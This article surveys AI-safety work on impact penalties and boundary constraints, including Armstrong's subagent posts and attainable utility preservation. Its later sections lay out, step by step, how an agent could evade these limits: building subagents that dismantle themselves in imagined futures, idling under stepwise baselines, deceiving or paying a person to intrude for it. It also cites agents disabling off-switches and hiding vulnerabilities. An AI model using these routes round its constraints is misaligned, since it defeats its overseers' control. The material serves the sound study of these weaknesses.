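# Evading low-impact and non-intrusion constraints by building subagents or prompting humans to act

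## What low-impact penalties and boundary constraints are meant to do

A low-impact penalty is a term in an AI system's objective that reduces the system's reward the more it changes the world or its own power over the world. A boundary constraint is a rule that forbids the system to intrude on people and other things that deserve protection, such as a household or an institution. Both ideas come from AI safety research and have the fairly modest aim of an AI that does its job and otherwise leaves the world alone. A suspected weakness of both is that an AI barred from doing something itself might build a machine to do it or persuade a person to do it, and a rule that covers only the AI's own conduct may then not apply.

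### Why limit side effects at all

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from ordinary instructions, such as filtering spam from an email account or curing one person's cancer. A weak system will carry these out more or less as its owner hopes, but a very powerful one could also satisfy them by shutting down the internet or killing the patient along with the tumour. The owner could add exceptions to the goal (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone), but the list would have to grow with the AI's power, because every new ability brings new ways of doing harm. A complete list would come close to a full statement of human values, which nobody has. Armstrong and Levinstein instead propose limiting how much the AI changes, so that even a badly chosen goal stays fairly harmless.

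Low-impact penalties are also useful for ordinary machines, because designers rarely write the right reward at the first attempt. They watch the system and correct its mistakes, which works well unless it has already done something irreversible, such as a factory robot wrecking expensive equipment. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) argue that an agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably stay able to pursue the correct one, even though neither the agent nor its designers can yet say what that goal is.

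### States, actions and values

Researchers usually state these proposals in the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by collecting rewards. For example, the *agent* might be a robot in a room with a vase and an empty shelf. The *state*, $s$, is everything that matters about the room at one moment: where the robot and the vase are, and whether the vase is whole. At each time step the robot takes an *action*, $a$, and the room passes into a new state. One available action, written $\varnothing$, is to do nothing, which has the same effect as switching the robot off for that step. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the robot takes in each state.

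The *reward*, $R$, is a number that the robot receives at each step. Here it is 1 when the vase first stands on the shelf and 0 at all other times. A *discount factor*, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 three steps ahead is worth $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. The *value* of a state is the discounted reward that the robot can expect from there if it follows the best policy.

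Suppose the robot needs three steps to shelve the vase. If it starts now, it can get a reward of 0.73. If it does nothing for one step first, it can get about 0.66, because the reward is then four steps away. If it smashes the vase, it can get 0. These numbers are usually written $Q_R(s,a)$, which is the discounted reward the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursues $R$ as well as it can. This is the agent's *attainable utility* for $R$. Even if the robot was built to sweep the floor and is not pursuing $R$, one can still calculate how well it could shelve vases if it tried.

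### Task reward minus a distance

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general form of an impact penalty like this. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the action produces, $s'_{t+1}$ is a *baseline* state for comparison, $d$ is some measure of the distance between them, and $\beta$ is a weight. They prefer a penalty to a flat prohibition because some tasks need irreversible acts. A robot that makes omelettes has to break eggs. A robot that crosses a room does not have to break the vase in its way, since it can walk round at the price of a few steps. With a suitable $\beta$ the penalty outweighs the few steps saved, but not the omelette.

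Finding a suitable weight for the penalty is difficult. Designers could start with a weight so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI begins to act. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the safe range might be tiny or might not exist, so the AI might already be dangerous at the first setting where it acts. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Alex Turner expected competing firms to keep loosening the penalty little by little. Turner was by then less hopeful that impact penalties could make very powerful AI safe, and thought a more realistic use for them was reducing side effects, such as broken vases, in the near future.

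The distance $d$ is where the proposals differ most.

**Twenty billion questions.** Armstrong and Levinstein measure change in the world directly. The designer picks an enormous number of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange or the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and carries on into the millions or billions. Let $V_w$ stand for the complete list of answers in a possible world $w$. Two worlds with the same list count as the same world, which gets round the difficulty that any act whatever moves some atoms somewhere. Let $X$ be the event that the AI comes on and $\neg X$ the event that it stays off. The penalty is

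$$D = \max_w \, \bigl| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \bigr|,$$

and the AI maximises $U = u - \mu D$, where $u$ scores the task and $\mu$ is the weight. The formula picks out the combination of answers whose probability depends most on whether the AI is running. If some combination is wildly improbable without the AI and has a probability of 0.4 with it, the AI has steered the world somewhere in particular, and $D$ is at least about 0.4. Nobody has to go and measure the air in Dhaka, because the AI works from its own estimates. The task score $u$ has a ceiling, so that the AI cannot pay for an enormous impact with an enormous success.

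Low-impact penalties track many quantities in the hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. Whether this works depends heavily on which quantities the designer picks. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, repeats a case in which an AI discovers that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, this shift is so large that killing every human would add almost nothing to the total. The designer therefore has to choose quantities that people care about, which brings back part of the problem of specifying human values.

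**Relative reachability.** Krakovna and colleagues count lost options. Let $\text{Reach}(x; y)$ be 1 if the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, and 0 if it cannot. (In the full version a state that takes longer to reach scores lower, by the same discounting as before.) A simple penalty would ask only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. But then any irreversible act earns the maximum penalty, and an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next ninety-nine. Relative reachability averages over all states in the set $S$ of possible states:

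$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\bigl(\text{Reach}(s'_t; s) - \text{Reach}(s_t; s),\, 0\bigr).$$

A room with two vases has four possible states if we ignore everything except whether each vase is whole. All four are reachable while both vases are whole. Breaking one vase puts two of the four permanently out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2. Breaking both puts three out of reach and raises the penalty to 3/4, so breaking the second vase still adds to the penalty.

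**Attainable utility preservation.** Turner and colleagues replace reachable states with achievable goals. Besides the task reward $R$, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which the agent does not pursue. The penalty is the change in how well it could pursue them:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \bigr|.$$

Since the size of a reward is arbitrary, they divide this sum by the total that the agent could attain after doing nothing, $\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$. Call the result the scaled penalty, $p(s,a)$. The agent then maximises

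$$R(s,a) - \lambda \, p(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight.

If the sweeping robot's only auxiliary reward is for shelving the vase, smashing the vase lowers its attainable utility from 0.66 to 0, a scaled penalty of 1. Starting to shelve the vase raises that utility to 0.73, a scaled penalty of about 0.11. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the robot's reward is reduced by 0.67 for smashing the vase and by about 0.07 for starting to shelve it.

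The formula penalizes the robot even for the helpful move because the bars stand for absolute difference, so a gain in ability adds as much to the penalty as an equal loss. Relative reachability penalizes only losses. Turner and colleagues chose to penalize both because of shutdown. An agent can't pursue any goal after it is shut down, so hiding from its operators to avoid shutdown would count as a large gain in ability, which a penalty on losses alone would ignore.

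The auxiliary rewards can be random. In Turner and colleagues' tests on small grid puzzles, five randomly generated rewards were enough to keep the agent from getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner. Turner's informal explanation on AXRP was that abilities tend to rise and fall together. A dead agent can achieve none of its possible goals, for example, and a faster one can achieve most of them sooner. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that a broken vase is bad because its owner can no longer use it, and asked why one would measure the robot's abilities instead. Turner answered that the robot's abilities are far easier to specify than a human's, and that they are informative about the human's prospects as long as the human can still correct the robot. The agent's abilities therefore serve as a proxy for everyone else's, and the proxy is reliable only to the extent that the two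 are linked.

### Compared with what?

All these measures need a baseline, and a poor one produces bad behaviour however good the measure of distance. Using the starting state, the obvious choice, penalises the agent even for changes it did not cause. This can lead to *interference*, in which an agent stops other people's activities to keep its own measured impact or intrusion low. In Krakovna and colleagues' toy sushi restaurant, an agent with this baseline pushes a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it, because eating the dish is irreversible.

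The *inaction baseline* avoids this by comparing the current state with the one that would have resulted had the agent done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. But suppose a vase on the belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent rescues it, and the agent is rewarded for doing so. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the rescued vase stays whole. Its best move is to collect the reward for lifting the vase off, then put it back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. In Filan's example, an AI cures cancer, then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

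The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in its latest step only. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it happens, and from then on the baseline includes the intact vase. Turner and colleagues' formula uses this baseline, since it compares each action with $\varnothing$ in the same state.

Looking one step ahead misses slow effects, however. Suppose the agent takes a vase from the floor and sets it on the belt. One step later the vase is whole, as it would have been on the floor, and a measure that looks only at breakage finds no difference. By the time the vase falls, its fall is part of what would happen anyway. The remedy is a *rollout*: take the state after the action and the state after inaction, let the agent do nothing for several further steps from each, and compare the two futures. In one of them the vase breaks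 and in the other it does not, so the agent pays when it puts the vase down. Krakovna and colleagues weigh together the whole run of later states, replacing the value $V$ of a state with

$$RV(s_t) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, V\bigl(s_{t+k}\bigr),$$

where $s_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ steps of inaction.

A puzzle from Turner and colleagues, in which the agent can disable its own off-switch within the first two steps, shows how much this matters. If the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, comparing disabling the switch now with waiting one step gives a penalty of only 1, because the agent could still disable the switch after waiting. Comparing it with actual shutdown would give a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. Consistent with this, their agent without rollouts failed the test.

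The stepwise baseline can also penalize an agent for preventing damage that its own earlier action would cause. If an agent opens a door and wind will wreck the room unless somebody closes it, the wrecked room becomes the outcome of doing nothing, so closing the door counts as an impact. Turner had no clean answer to this case in 2021. Naiff and Goel mention a self-driving car about to enter a bend, where doing nothing means a crash and so is not a safe baseline.

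Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability and attainable utility, each with the stepwise baseline and rollouts, avoided interference and offsetting and penalised greater damage more heavily. They call this a bare minimum, which seems right. The tests used small grids where an agent could move around and push things. As Filan remarked, an agent in such a world can't build a massive computer to do its bidding, so the experiments could not have shown what a penalised agent does when it can delegate.

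### Impact penalties on present-day agents

Researchers have since tried variants of these penalties on language-model agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of Turner and colleagues' formula but replaces attainable utilities with scores that weaker AI models give to each proposed action. The penalty is the total gap between those scores and the scores of a cautious default. Overman and Bayati tested it on 300 real software repairs, using a coding agent that was instructed about half the time to hide a vulnerability in its most thorough solution. Without the penalty, 55% of the chosen solutions contained a vulnerability. With the penalty set to a target of 5%, exactly 5% did, but the share of working repairs fell from 29% to 14.3%, not far above the 12% achieved by the cautious default alone.

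*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested a narrower penalty. Its agents could edit only their own files, and when the official reviewer was unavailable, they began making changes for one another. On tasks that invited harm, penalising favours that broke an absent team's software cut the harmful share of favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. *RLVP* (2026) trains agents with even more specific penalties, for violations that a program can check, such as acting without first verifying a precondition. It brings violations close to zero on its simpler tasks. This approach works where designers know beforehand what to forbid, whereas general impact penalties were meant to work without that knowledge. In theoretical work, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends attainable utility preservation to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

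Constraints on side effects are still needed. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents on long computer tasks, found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 caused harmful side effects while making real progress on their tasks. But none of these experiments penalizes a language-model agent for changes in its own attainable utility, so the evidence for the original formulas still comes from toy worlds.

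### Boundaries

Boundary constraints are concerned mainly with where a change happens, and only secondarily with its size. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* gives some examples: a bacterium lives only as long as its membrane holds, a nation is sovereign only while nobody invades it, and a human mind keeps its integrity by filtering incoming information. Keeping such things safe may therefore be largely a matter of leaving their boundaries intact, which an AI could do without knowing what the people inside want. Andrew Critch developed the idea in a 2022 series of posts, listed in *«Boundaries/Membranes» AI safety compilation*, and the researcher known as davidad took it up as a possible safety rule for powerful AI. According to *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, the idea is attractive because the first such systems would need only enough ethics to be safe,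 and could leave the rest for later. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad says the goal is to formalise injunctions against harming people and against disrespecting their autonomy. Under such a rule, a robot may completely rearrange its own workshop but may not enter a neighbour's locked house to move a single cup. Critch's formal version defines boundaries by the flow of causes and information, so it can also cover things without walls, such as a mind or an institution.

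### The question of delegation

Penalties and boundaries are restrictions on a particular AI. Stuart Armstrong's *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) points out that such restrictions don't necessarily apply to what the AI creates. An AI told to achieve something within a fixed number of computer cycles can use some of them to build a second AI with the same goal and no limit. A limit on energy fails in the same way. An Oracle, an AI that only answers questions, can stay in its isolated computer as instructed while it arranges for a copy of itself outside it. An off-switch also becomes much less useful, because an AI that willingly lets people turn it off has no reason to want them to be able to turn off the machines it has already set to work. Armstrong's follow-up, *Tackling the subagent problem* (January 2016), describes building a powerful subagent as a solution to many of the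 goals an AI could have.

A *subagent* is a system that the agent builds or starts and that then acts in the world on its own, though Armstrong thought the term almost impossible to define exactly. Armstrong was more hopeful about low impact than about most other restrictions, because creating a subagent is itself an influential act, so limits on an AI's influence should also cover influence through a subagent. The main worry was that the definition of influence might have loopholes. The hope is reasonable for the "twenty billion questions" formula, which compares whole worlds with and without the AI and so includes a subagent's effects on, for example, the Shanghai stock exchange. But the later measures, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, assess what the agent itself can still do, so they count a subagent's power only as far as it changes the agent's own.

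## What counts as acting through someone or something else

In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong lists cases that make "subagent" difficult to define, which makes it difficult to write a rule forbidding an AI to create one. An AI might found a corporation that keeps pursuing the AI's purpose as its staff come and go. It might leave a thousand pieces of code on different computers that exchange messages only occasionally, so that no single piece does much. It might hire an employee, seduce someone into helping, or start a meme (an idea that spreads from person to person) and so put much of humanity to work. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer.

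The definition would also have to exclude harmless delegation. A commenter on *Tackling the subagent problem* pointed out that people send each other on errands all the time. AI systems now do much the same. Developers who follow Anthropic's guide *Build an orchestration mode* can have a model split every substantial request among parallel subagents.

### Reactive planners and a hundred doors

Armstrong's best idea in 2015 was that a subagent is a reactive intelligence that can plan, which could be detected by its influence on the outcomes of chance events. For example, a meteor heading for Earth should have an enormous effect on the future, so if something diverts it and it has hardly any effect, something is probably watching and planning. Armstrong saw two faults in this. First, an AI under such a rule would program its machines not to react, however the definition used that word. Second,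 the test could give the opposite of the right answer. If an alien on an asteroid will reorganise the solar system only if it finds no subagent on Earth, the world without a subagent is the one that shows signs of planning.

The 2016 follow-up instead explores a scale based on information processing. Clippy, an imaginary AI, wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door permanently seals the rest. Clippy is about to fall asleep but can first program a simple robot to open a door. The robot has a sound recorder, and a few seconds after Clippy falls asleep, an announcement will reveal the right door. The robot has a 1% chance of success if it picks a door at random and a 100% chance if it uses the announcement. The difference between these chances measures how much the robot can do with information that Clippy never had.

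Armstrong then adds a human guard. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, a robot with a cannon has to see where the guard is standing, and a robot with neither has to bargain, charm or trick its way past. More guards and obstacles would give a finer scale, from a prepared action such as opening a random door at the bottom to Clippy moving into the robot and running it directly at the top. Armstrong still expected the idea to fail without something more, and the guard example shows one reason why. The more force or planning Clippy supplies in advance, the less the robot has to work out for itself, so a limit on the robot's information processing would give Clippy a reason to supply the bomb.

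### Why a definition tells the AI what to build

Most definitions only have to sort things that already exist, but one used to prohibit subagents also has to withstand an AI that is looking for a way around it, since the AI could build any machine the definition still allows. Suppose designers try to rule out subagents by requiring that the AI's influence would end if the AI stopped. Armstrong argues that the AI would build powerful subagents programmed to undo their own effects if anyone destroyed the AI. These subagents would pass the test and stay powerful for as long as the AI survived.

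Recent definitions of agency leave similar loopholes. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires five elements, including standing intent and the ability to revise behaviour after feedback, and calls a system that lacks any of them at most a "delegated system". Under the criteria in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), a machine that keeps no memory between interactions is not an agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into three classes: those that react without memory, those that have memory but follow fixed rules, and those whose rules change with their own activity. Only the third class can contain agents. None of these authors was drafting a prohibition, and Kagan and colleagues offer only a necessary condition.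 But an AI under a ban based on any of these definitions could build a machine that lacks a required property and still does the task, since a machine doesn't need to be able to revise its own rules to carry a parcel out of a house.

Another approach is to look for influence instead of agency. In *Detecting agents and subagents*, also from 2015, Armstrong takes a slice of space and time around the moment when a powerful AI is switched on, and defines the agent as whatever part of the slice it would be most valuable to know about or change. If that importance suddenly moved elsewhere, the AI would probably have created a subagent. An AI could try to hide by making its behaviour depend on the position of every atom in the solar system, so that every atom became important. To counter this, Armstrong suggests imagining the AI removed and checking whether the atoms still matter. A commenter remarked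 that this approach defines powerful things. It might detect a superintelligence, but it would probably miss a small robot that burgles one house, because the robot affects few people besides the householder, even though a boundary constraint should prevent burglary.

One can also do without a definition. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) models a subagent as just a new physical process that the agent can start. For example, a car-making AI can build a second assembly line that either obeys a stop signal or ignores it, and the model compares what each line would go on to do. Another commenter on Armstrong's 2016 post suspected that removing an AI's incentive to build subagents would be much easier than forbidding it to build them.

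### The robot and the boulder

Perhaps a rule could instead take account of everything the intermediary *could* do, where an *intermediary* is whatever stands between the agent and the effect, whether a subagent, an object or a human. Armstrong argues against this in the 2020 post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, using a toy world in which an AI incurs a penalty for being able to reach a red button. The AI builds a robot that passes right beside the button, and has hard-wired it to go straight on. Such a rule would add the robot's apparent ability to turn and press the button to the AI's penalty. Armstrong compares the robot to a boulder rolling along the same path. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn, because its momentum fixes its path. The robot's programming fixes its path too, so the laws of physics rule out a turn in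 both cases. Armstrong could see no difference that would make the question sensible for the robot but not for the boulder.

The robot is like the boulder even though somebody could reprogram it, because somebody could also deflect the boulder. In both cases, the ability to change course belongs to whoever intervenes, not to the moving object. The same problem arises even without an intermediary. Armstrong points out that an AI can walk past the button without a penalty if it disables its own ability to turn, because it then can't change course, somewhat like the boulder.

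### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) looks at what a system would do rather than what it could do. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water very well, but it would not change its size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

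Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. It can go left or right, and it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If the cheese were usually on the left, or if the ice usually sent the mouse the wrong way, left would be the better choice. A mouse that learned of the change would switch, which makes it an agent.

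The formal test separates events from the mechanisms behind them. The mouse's choice is an event, and its mechanism is the mouse's rule for choosing. The mouse's position depends in the same way on how slippery the ice is, and its meal on how the cheese is placed. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed, and lets the mouse learn. If the mouse's rule changes, the experimenter repeats the test with the mouse's choice cut off from its effects. A mouse that was choosing for the sake of the cheese now has no reason to change its rule. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, under assumptions that include perfectly optimising agents.

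By this test, neither the robot nor the boulder is an agent. If someone dug a pit across their path, going straight on would have a different result, but both would still do it and fall in. Kenton and colleagues add that an existing thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires its heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* does count as an agent. The same goes for an AI policy that stopped learning when its training ended.

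By this reasoning, the hard-wired robot and its builder together form an agent. So do a boulder and the AI that aimed it, provided the AI would have aimed differently on a different slope. A boulder loosened by rain is not part of an agent, because the rain would not have adapted to a different slope. The useful distinction is therefore whether someone aimed the object, which seems a better test than any property of the object itself. But a ban on creating anything of this kind would be far too broad, because it would prevent an AI from setting a thermostat. If the machine is instead judged apart from its builder, the hard-wired robot is allowed.

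In the comments on their online post, also called *Discovering Agents*, one of the authors suggested reserving the term "proper agents" for systems that are agentic in themselves. A thermostat inherits its agency from its designers and a spinal reflex from evolution, whereas a human can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. A reader objected that the definition mostly shows how hard it is to identify agents, since someone must first decide what counts as a policy. The author largely agreed, saying that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment and that the work's main value is conceptual.

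Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every part of agency depends on such choices: where the system ends, whether it is the source of its actions, whether it has a goal and whether it adapts. They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holding a stick can count the stick as part of themselves or as part of the world. Kagan and colleagues object that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

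A rule on delegation has to settle whether an AI and its robot are one agent or two. When a human and a robot share a goal, Kenton and colleagues' procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error. The error would be useful for a subagent built to share its maker's goal, because the subagent's acts would count as the maker's own. But it would also treat the AI and any person who happened to want the same thing as one agent.

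### Five ways to fetch a parcel

Since no definition settles the matter, it helps to have particular acts to compare. Suppose an AI wants a parcel from Bob's locked house and must not intrude there. Bob has not agreed to part with the parcel. His neighbour Alice has a spare key. The AI never enters the house itself, but the parcel comes out in each of these cases:

- *Robot.* The AI builds a robot that gets into the house, finds the parcel and brings it out.
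- *Rolling cart.* The AI sets a heavy cart rolling downhill. It crashes through Bob's door and carries the parcel out at the back.
- *Deceived neighbour.* The AI tells Alice, falsely, that Bob wants the parcel fetched, and she fetches it.
- *Hired neighbour.* The AI pays Alice to fetch the parcel. She knows that Bob has not agreed.
- *Informed neighbour.* Alice asks the AI where the parcel is. It answers truthfully, and she goes in and takes it.

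| Case | Can the intermediary decide? | What does it know? | Is it free to refuse? | What control does the AI keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | How to get the parcel, but not whether to | What its sensors and programming provide | No | As much as the AI builds in |
| Rolling cart | No | Nothing | No | None once it is moving |
| Deceived neighbour | Yes | A falsehood about Bob's wishes | Yes, but she is misinformed | It can admit the lie before she goes in |
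| Hired neighbour | Yes | The truth | Yes, unless she badly needs the money | It can withdraw the offer |
| Informed neighbour | Yes | The truth | Yes | It can only ask her to stop |

The better a robot copes with surprises, the more it differs from the cart. If Bob has moved the parcel to the attic, a robot that can search will still find it, but one with a fixed route will miss it, as the cart will.

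Alice is an agent in all three cases, since she would stay at home if she learned that the parcel had gone. But Kenton and colleagues note that people can be almost perfect agents in some settings and as easy to manipulate as tools in others, and the deceived Alice is a bit of both. She decides to do Bob a favour, and the AI uses a lie to make that decision serve another purpose. The hired Alice makes the same trip knowing the facts, for a reason the AI gave her. The informed Alice goes in for her own reason, after getting only a fact from the AI.

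How much control the AI keeps over an intermediary varies separately from the other factors. The cart is the simplest intermediary, but the AI loses control of it immediately. A robot that the AI steers by radio is hardly more separate from the AI than Bohr's stick is from the person holding it, but the AI could also build a robot that it cannot call back. In Armstrong's analysis, a subagent's actions are the agent's own when the agent has total control over the subagent. An AI that doesn't want its robot's actions to count as its own therefore has a reason to give up some control over the robot.

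## How a subagent escapes a penalty tied to its builder

In his 2020 series of posts *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong works out how much control an AI would have to give up and what it would gain. He tracks an impact penalty turn by turn in small grid worlds as one robot builds another. A penalty on the first robot's abilities often puts almost no limit on the second's. The size of that limit depends on the baseline and on whether the penalty is for gaining or losing abilities.

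### Two buttons

In the main example from *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, the agent is a robot that moves one square per turn, horizontally or vertically. It can handle objects in the eight squares around it. Three parts beside it fit together into a second robot with the same abilities. The task reward is 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button in the east, and 0 otherwise. A door just before the button lets robots through only eastwards.

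The penalty uses a single auxiliary reward, $R$, which is 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. The penalty depends on how well the agent could collect this reward, even though the agent isn't trying to. The button stands for anything designers would not want an AI to get better at reaching. Armstrong suggests imagining that any robot spending too long near the button has a small chance of letting the AI out into the real world.

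With no second robot about, the best way to pursue $R$ is to walk to the red button. From a state $s$ in which the button is $d$ steps away, the agent's attainable utility is therefore

$$V(s) = \gamma^{d}.$$

The agent starts eight steps from the button. With a discount factor of 0.95, its attainable utility is $0.95^8$, or about 0.66. A step towards the button raises this to 0.70 and a step away lowers it to 0.63. The agent maximises the task reward minus $\lambda D$, where $D$ is the change in attainable utility from its baseline value and $\lambda$ is the weight.

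### Why an idle agent pays nothing

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, if the agent did nothing on its latest turn, the actual and baseline states are the same and $D$ is zero. An agent that keeps doing nothing therefore incurs no further penalty. This is harmless as long as an inactive agent also gets nothing done, but an agent with a subagent can remain inactive while the subagent does the work.

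When the agent stands still, the penalty is zero under a stepwise baseline, whatever it measures, because any sensible measure of distance gives zero between a state and itself. Suppose designers combined the "twenty billion questions" with a stepwise baseline. Both readings of the air pressure in Dhaka would then come from the state after the agent stood still, so they would match even if the subagent were demolishing the city. In a world with chance events the two states can differ a little, but largely because of that randomness. Armstrong and Levinstein's own formula does not have this problem, because its baseline is a world in which the AI was never turned on.

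So under this baseline the only penalties that matter are those for building the subagent.

### How building can be free

The agent first builds the second robot's body without legs. While building, the agent stays eight steps from the red button, as it would have if it had done nothing, so its attainable utility is 0.66 either way. Next it installs a program that tells the robot to do nothing for the first two turns and then do whatever the agent has chosen. Finally it attaches the legs and switches the robot on.

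Switching on the subagent incurs no penalty either. The agent's attainable utility is what it could get if it now pursued only the red button. Because the subagent will stay idle for two turns, it can neither get there sooner nor stand in the way. The agent's best plan for $R$ is still to walk there alone, which is worth 0.66 as before. This holds even if the red button is right beside the subagent, because finishing the subagent takes one turn and its first step takes another, and the agent could have walked there itself in those two turns. The agent then stands still permanently, and two turns later the subagent can act without restrictions.

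As a commenter on the post summarised it, an agent can achieve a penalised goal without the penalty by building a subagent slightly worse at the goal than itself and letting it act. The subagent doesn't improve on the best that its builder could do alone, so the builder's attainable utility doesn't change.

Armstrong also gives a general recipe for Turner and colleagues' formula, which penalises changes in $Q_{R_i}$, the builder's attainable utility for each auxiliary reward $R_i$. The agent gives the subagent this program: if the builder starts pursuing an auxiliary reward on the next turn, take yourself apart, and otherwise get on with the task. To calculate the penalty for building it, one imagines the builder pursuing $R_i$. In that imagined future the subagent takes itself apart, and the world is as it would have been without it. Therefore

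$$Q_{R_i}(s, \text{build}) = Q_{R_i}(s, \varnothing),$$

and the penalty is zero for every auxiliary reward, whether there are five or five thousand. In reality the builder pursues none of them, so the subagent never has to take itself apart.

The subagent could also avoid the penalty without self-destruction, by helping or hindering the builder just enough to leave the builder's attainable utility unchanged. Armstrong expects that a subagent able to help a lot or hinder a lot could usually find the right amount in between.

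The recipe treats building as a single action. If building takes several turns, the order of the steps matters, because a nearly finished robot that the agent could still program to press the red button would give the agent a new ability and so incur a penalty. To avoid this, the agent has to choose the program first, wire it in so that it is hard to change, and then build the rest of the robot around it.

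The subagent must also be able to tell which goal its builder is pursuing. Another commenter suspected that this was circular, because the builder's best action depends on what the subagent will do, which depends on the builder's best action. Armstrong replied that the builder wrote the subagent's program and so knows how it will respond. The builder could also let the subagent inspect its internal state, or program it to get out of the way whenever the builder starts to move. The best way to pursue $R$ is then clearly to walk to the red button rather than stand still. This works on a grid with one red button. Hundreds of auxiliary rewards would require more elaborate signals, but the two machines are cooperating and can agree on them beforehand.

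### How much power the subagent can gain

*Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* describes another of Armstrong's worlds, where more is at stake than a robot pressing a blue button a few turns early. The agent stands at one end of a very long corridor, with a blue button at the other. Every three squares along the wall there is an alcove containing a glowing square, and the alcoves alternate between one and two squares deep. A robot that reaches a glowing square can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

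The designers want to prevent that, so they add a red button that can be reached only by teleporting and give it a large reward, $\Omega$. If the nearest glowing square is $k$ moves away, the agent needs $k$ turns to get there and one more to teleport to the red button, so its attainable utility is $\Omega\gamma^{k+1}$. It starts two moves away, which with a discount factor of 0.95 gives $0.86\,\Omega$. One move closer would give $0.90\,\Omega$, and if $\Omega$ is large enough, the penalty for even that small rise exceeds the blue button's reward. So far the penalty works as the designers wanted, because the agent zigzags down the corridor, always keeping two moves from the nearest glowing square.

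But suppose the parts for a second robot are within reach. The agent can build it in a square to the side without moving nearer to a glowing square or improving on its own best route to the red button. The agent then stands still, while the subagent can go anywhere. The subagent takes two turns to reach a glowing square and one to teleport to the blue button, so building it is faster whenever walking would take more than three turns longer than building. If the blue button is 50 moves away and building takes ten turns, the subagent presses it on turn 13, and the reward is worth about 0.51 instead of the 0.08 from walking.

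Forbidding the agent to stand still would not help much, since it could step back and forth instead. If the penalty covers only gains in ability, the subagent can take its builder apart, with the builder's help, because a dismantled robot gains no ability. If the penalty covers losses too, the subagent can commit, before dismantling the builder, to teleporting to the red button within two turns if the builder ever asks. The builder never asks, but because it could, its attainable utility stays high even when it is in pieces. The plan works even if the task requires the builder itself to be on the blue button, since the subagent can disable the builder and carry it there.

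### What rollouts change

Krakovna and colleagues use rollouts to handle delayed effects, such as the vase on the conveyor belt, but rollouts also help against subagents. They compare two futures in which the builder takes no further action, one with the subagent and one without. If the subagent changes the builder's attainable utility at any point, the change adds to the penalty for building it.

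The earlier trick worked because the subagent could tell the imagined builder, which headed for the red button, from the real one, which stood still. In an inaction rollout, the imagined builder also stands still, at least for the length of the rollout, so the subagent cannot tell the two apart and has to behave in reality as it would in the rollout.

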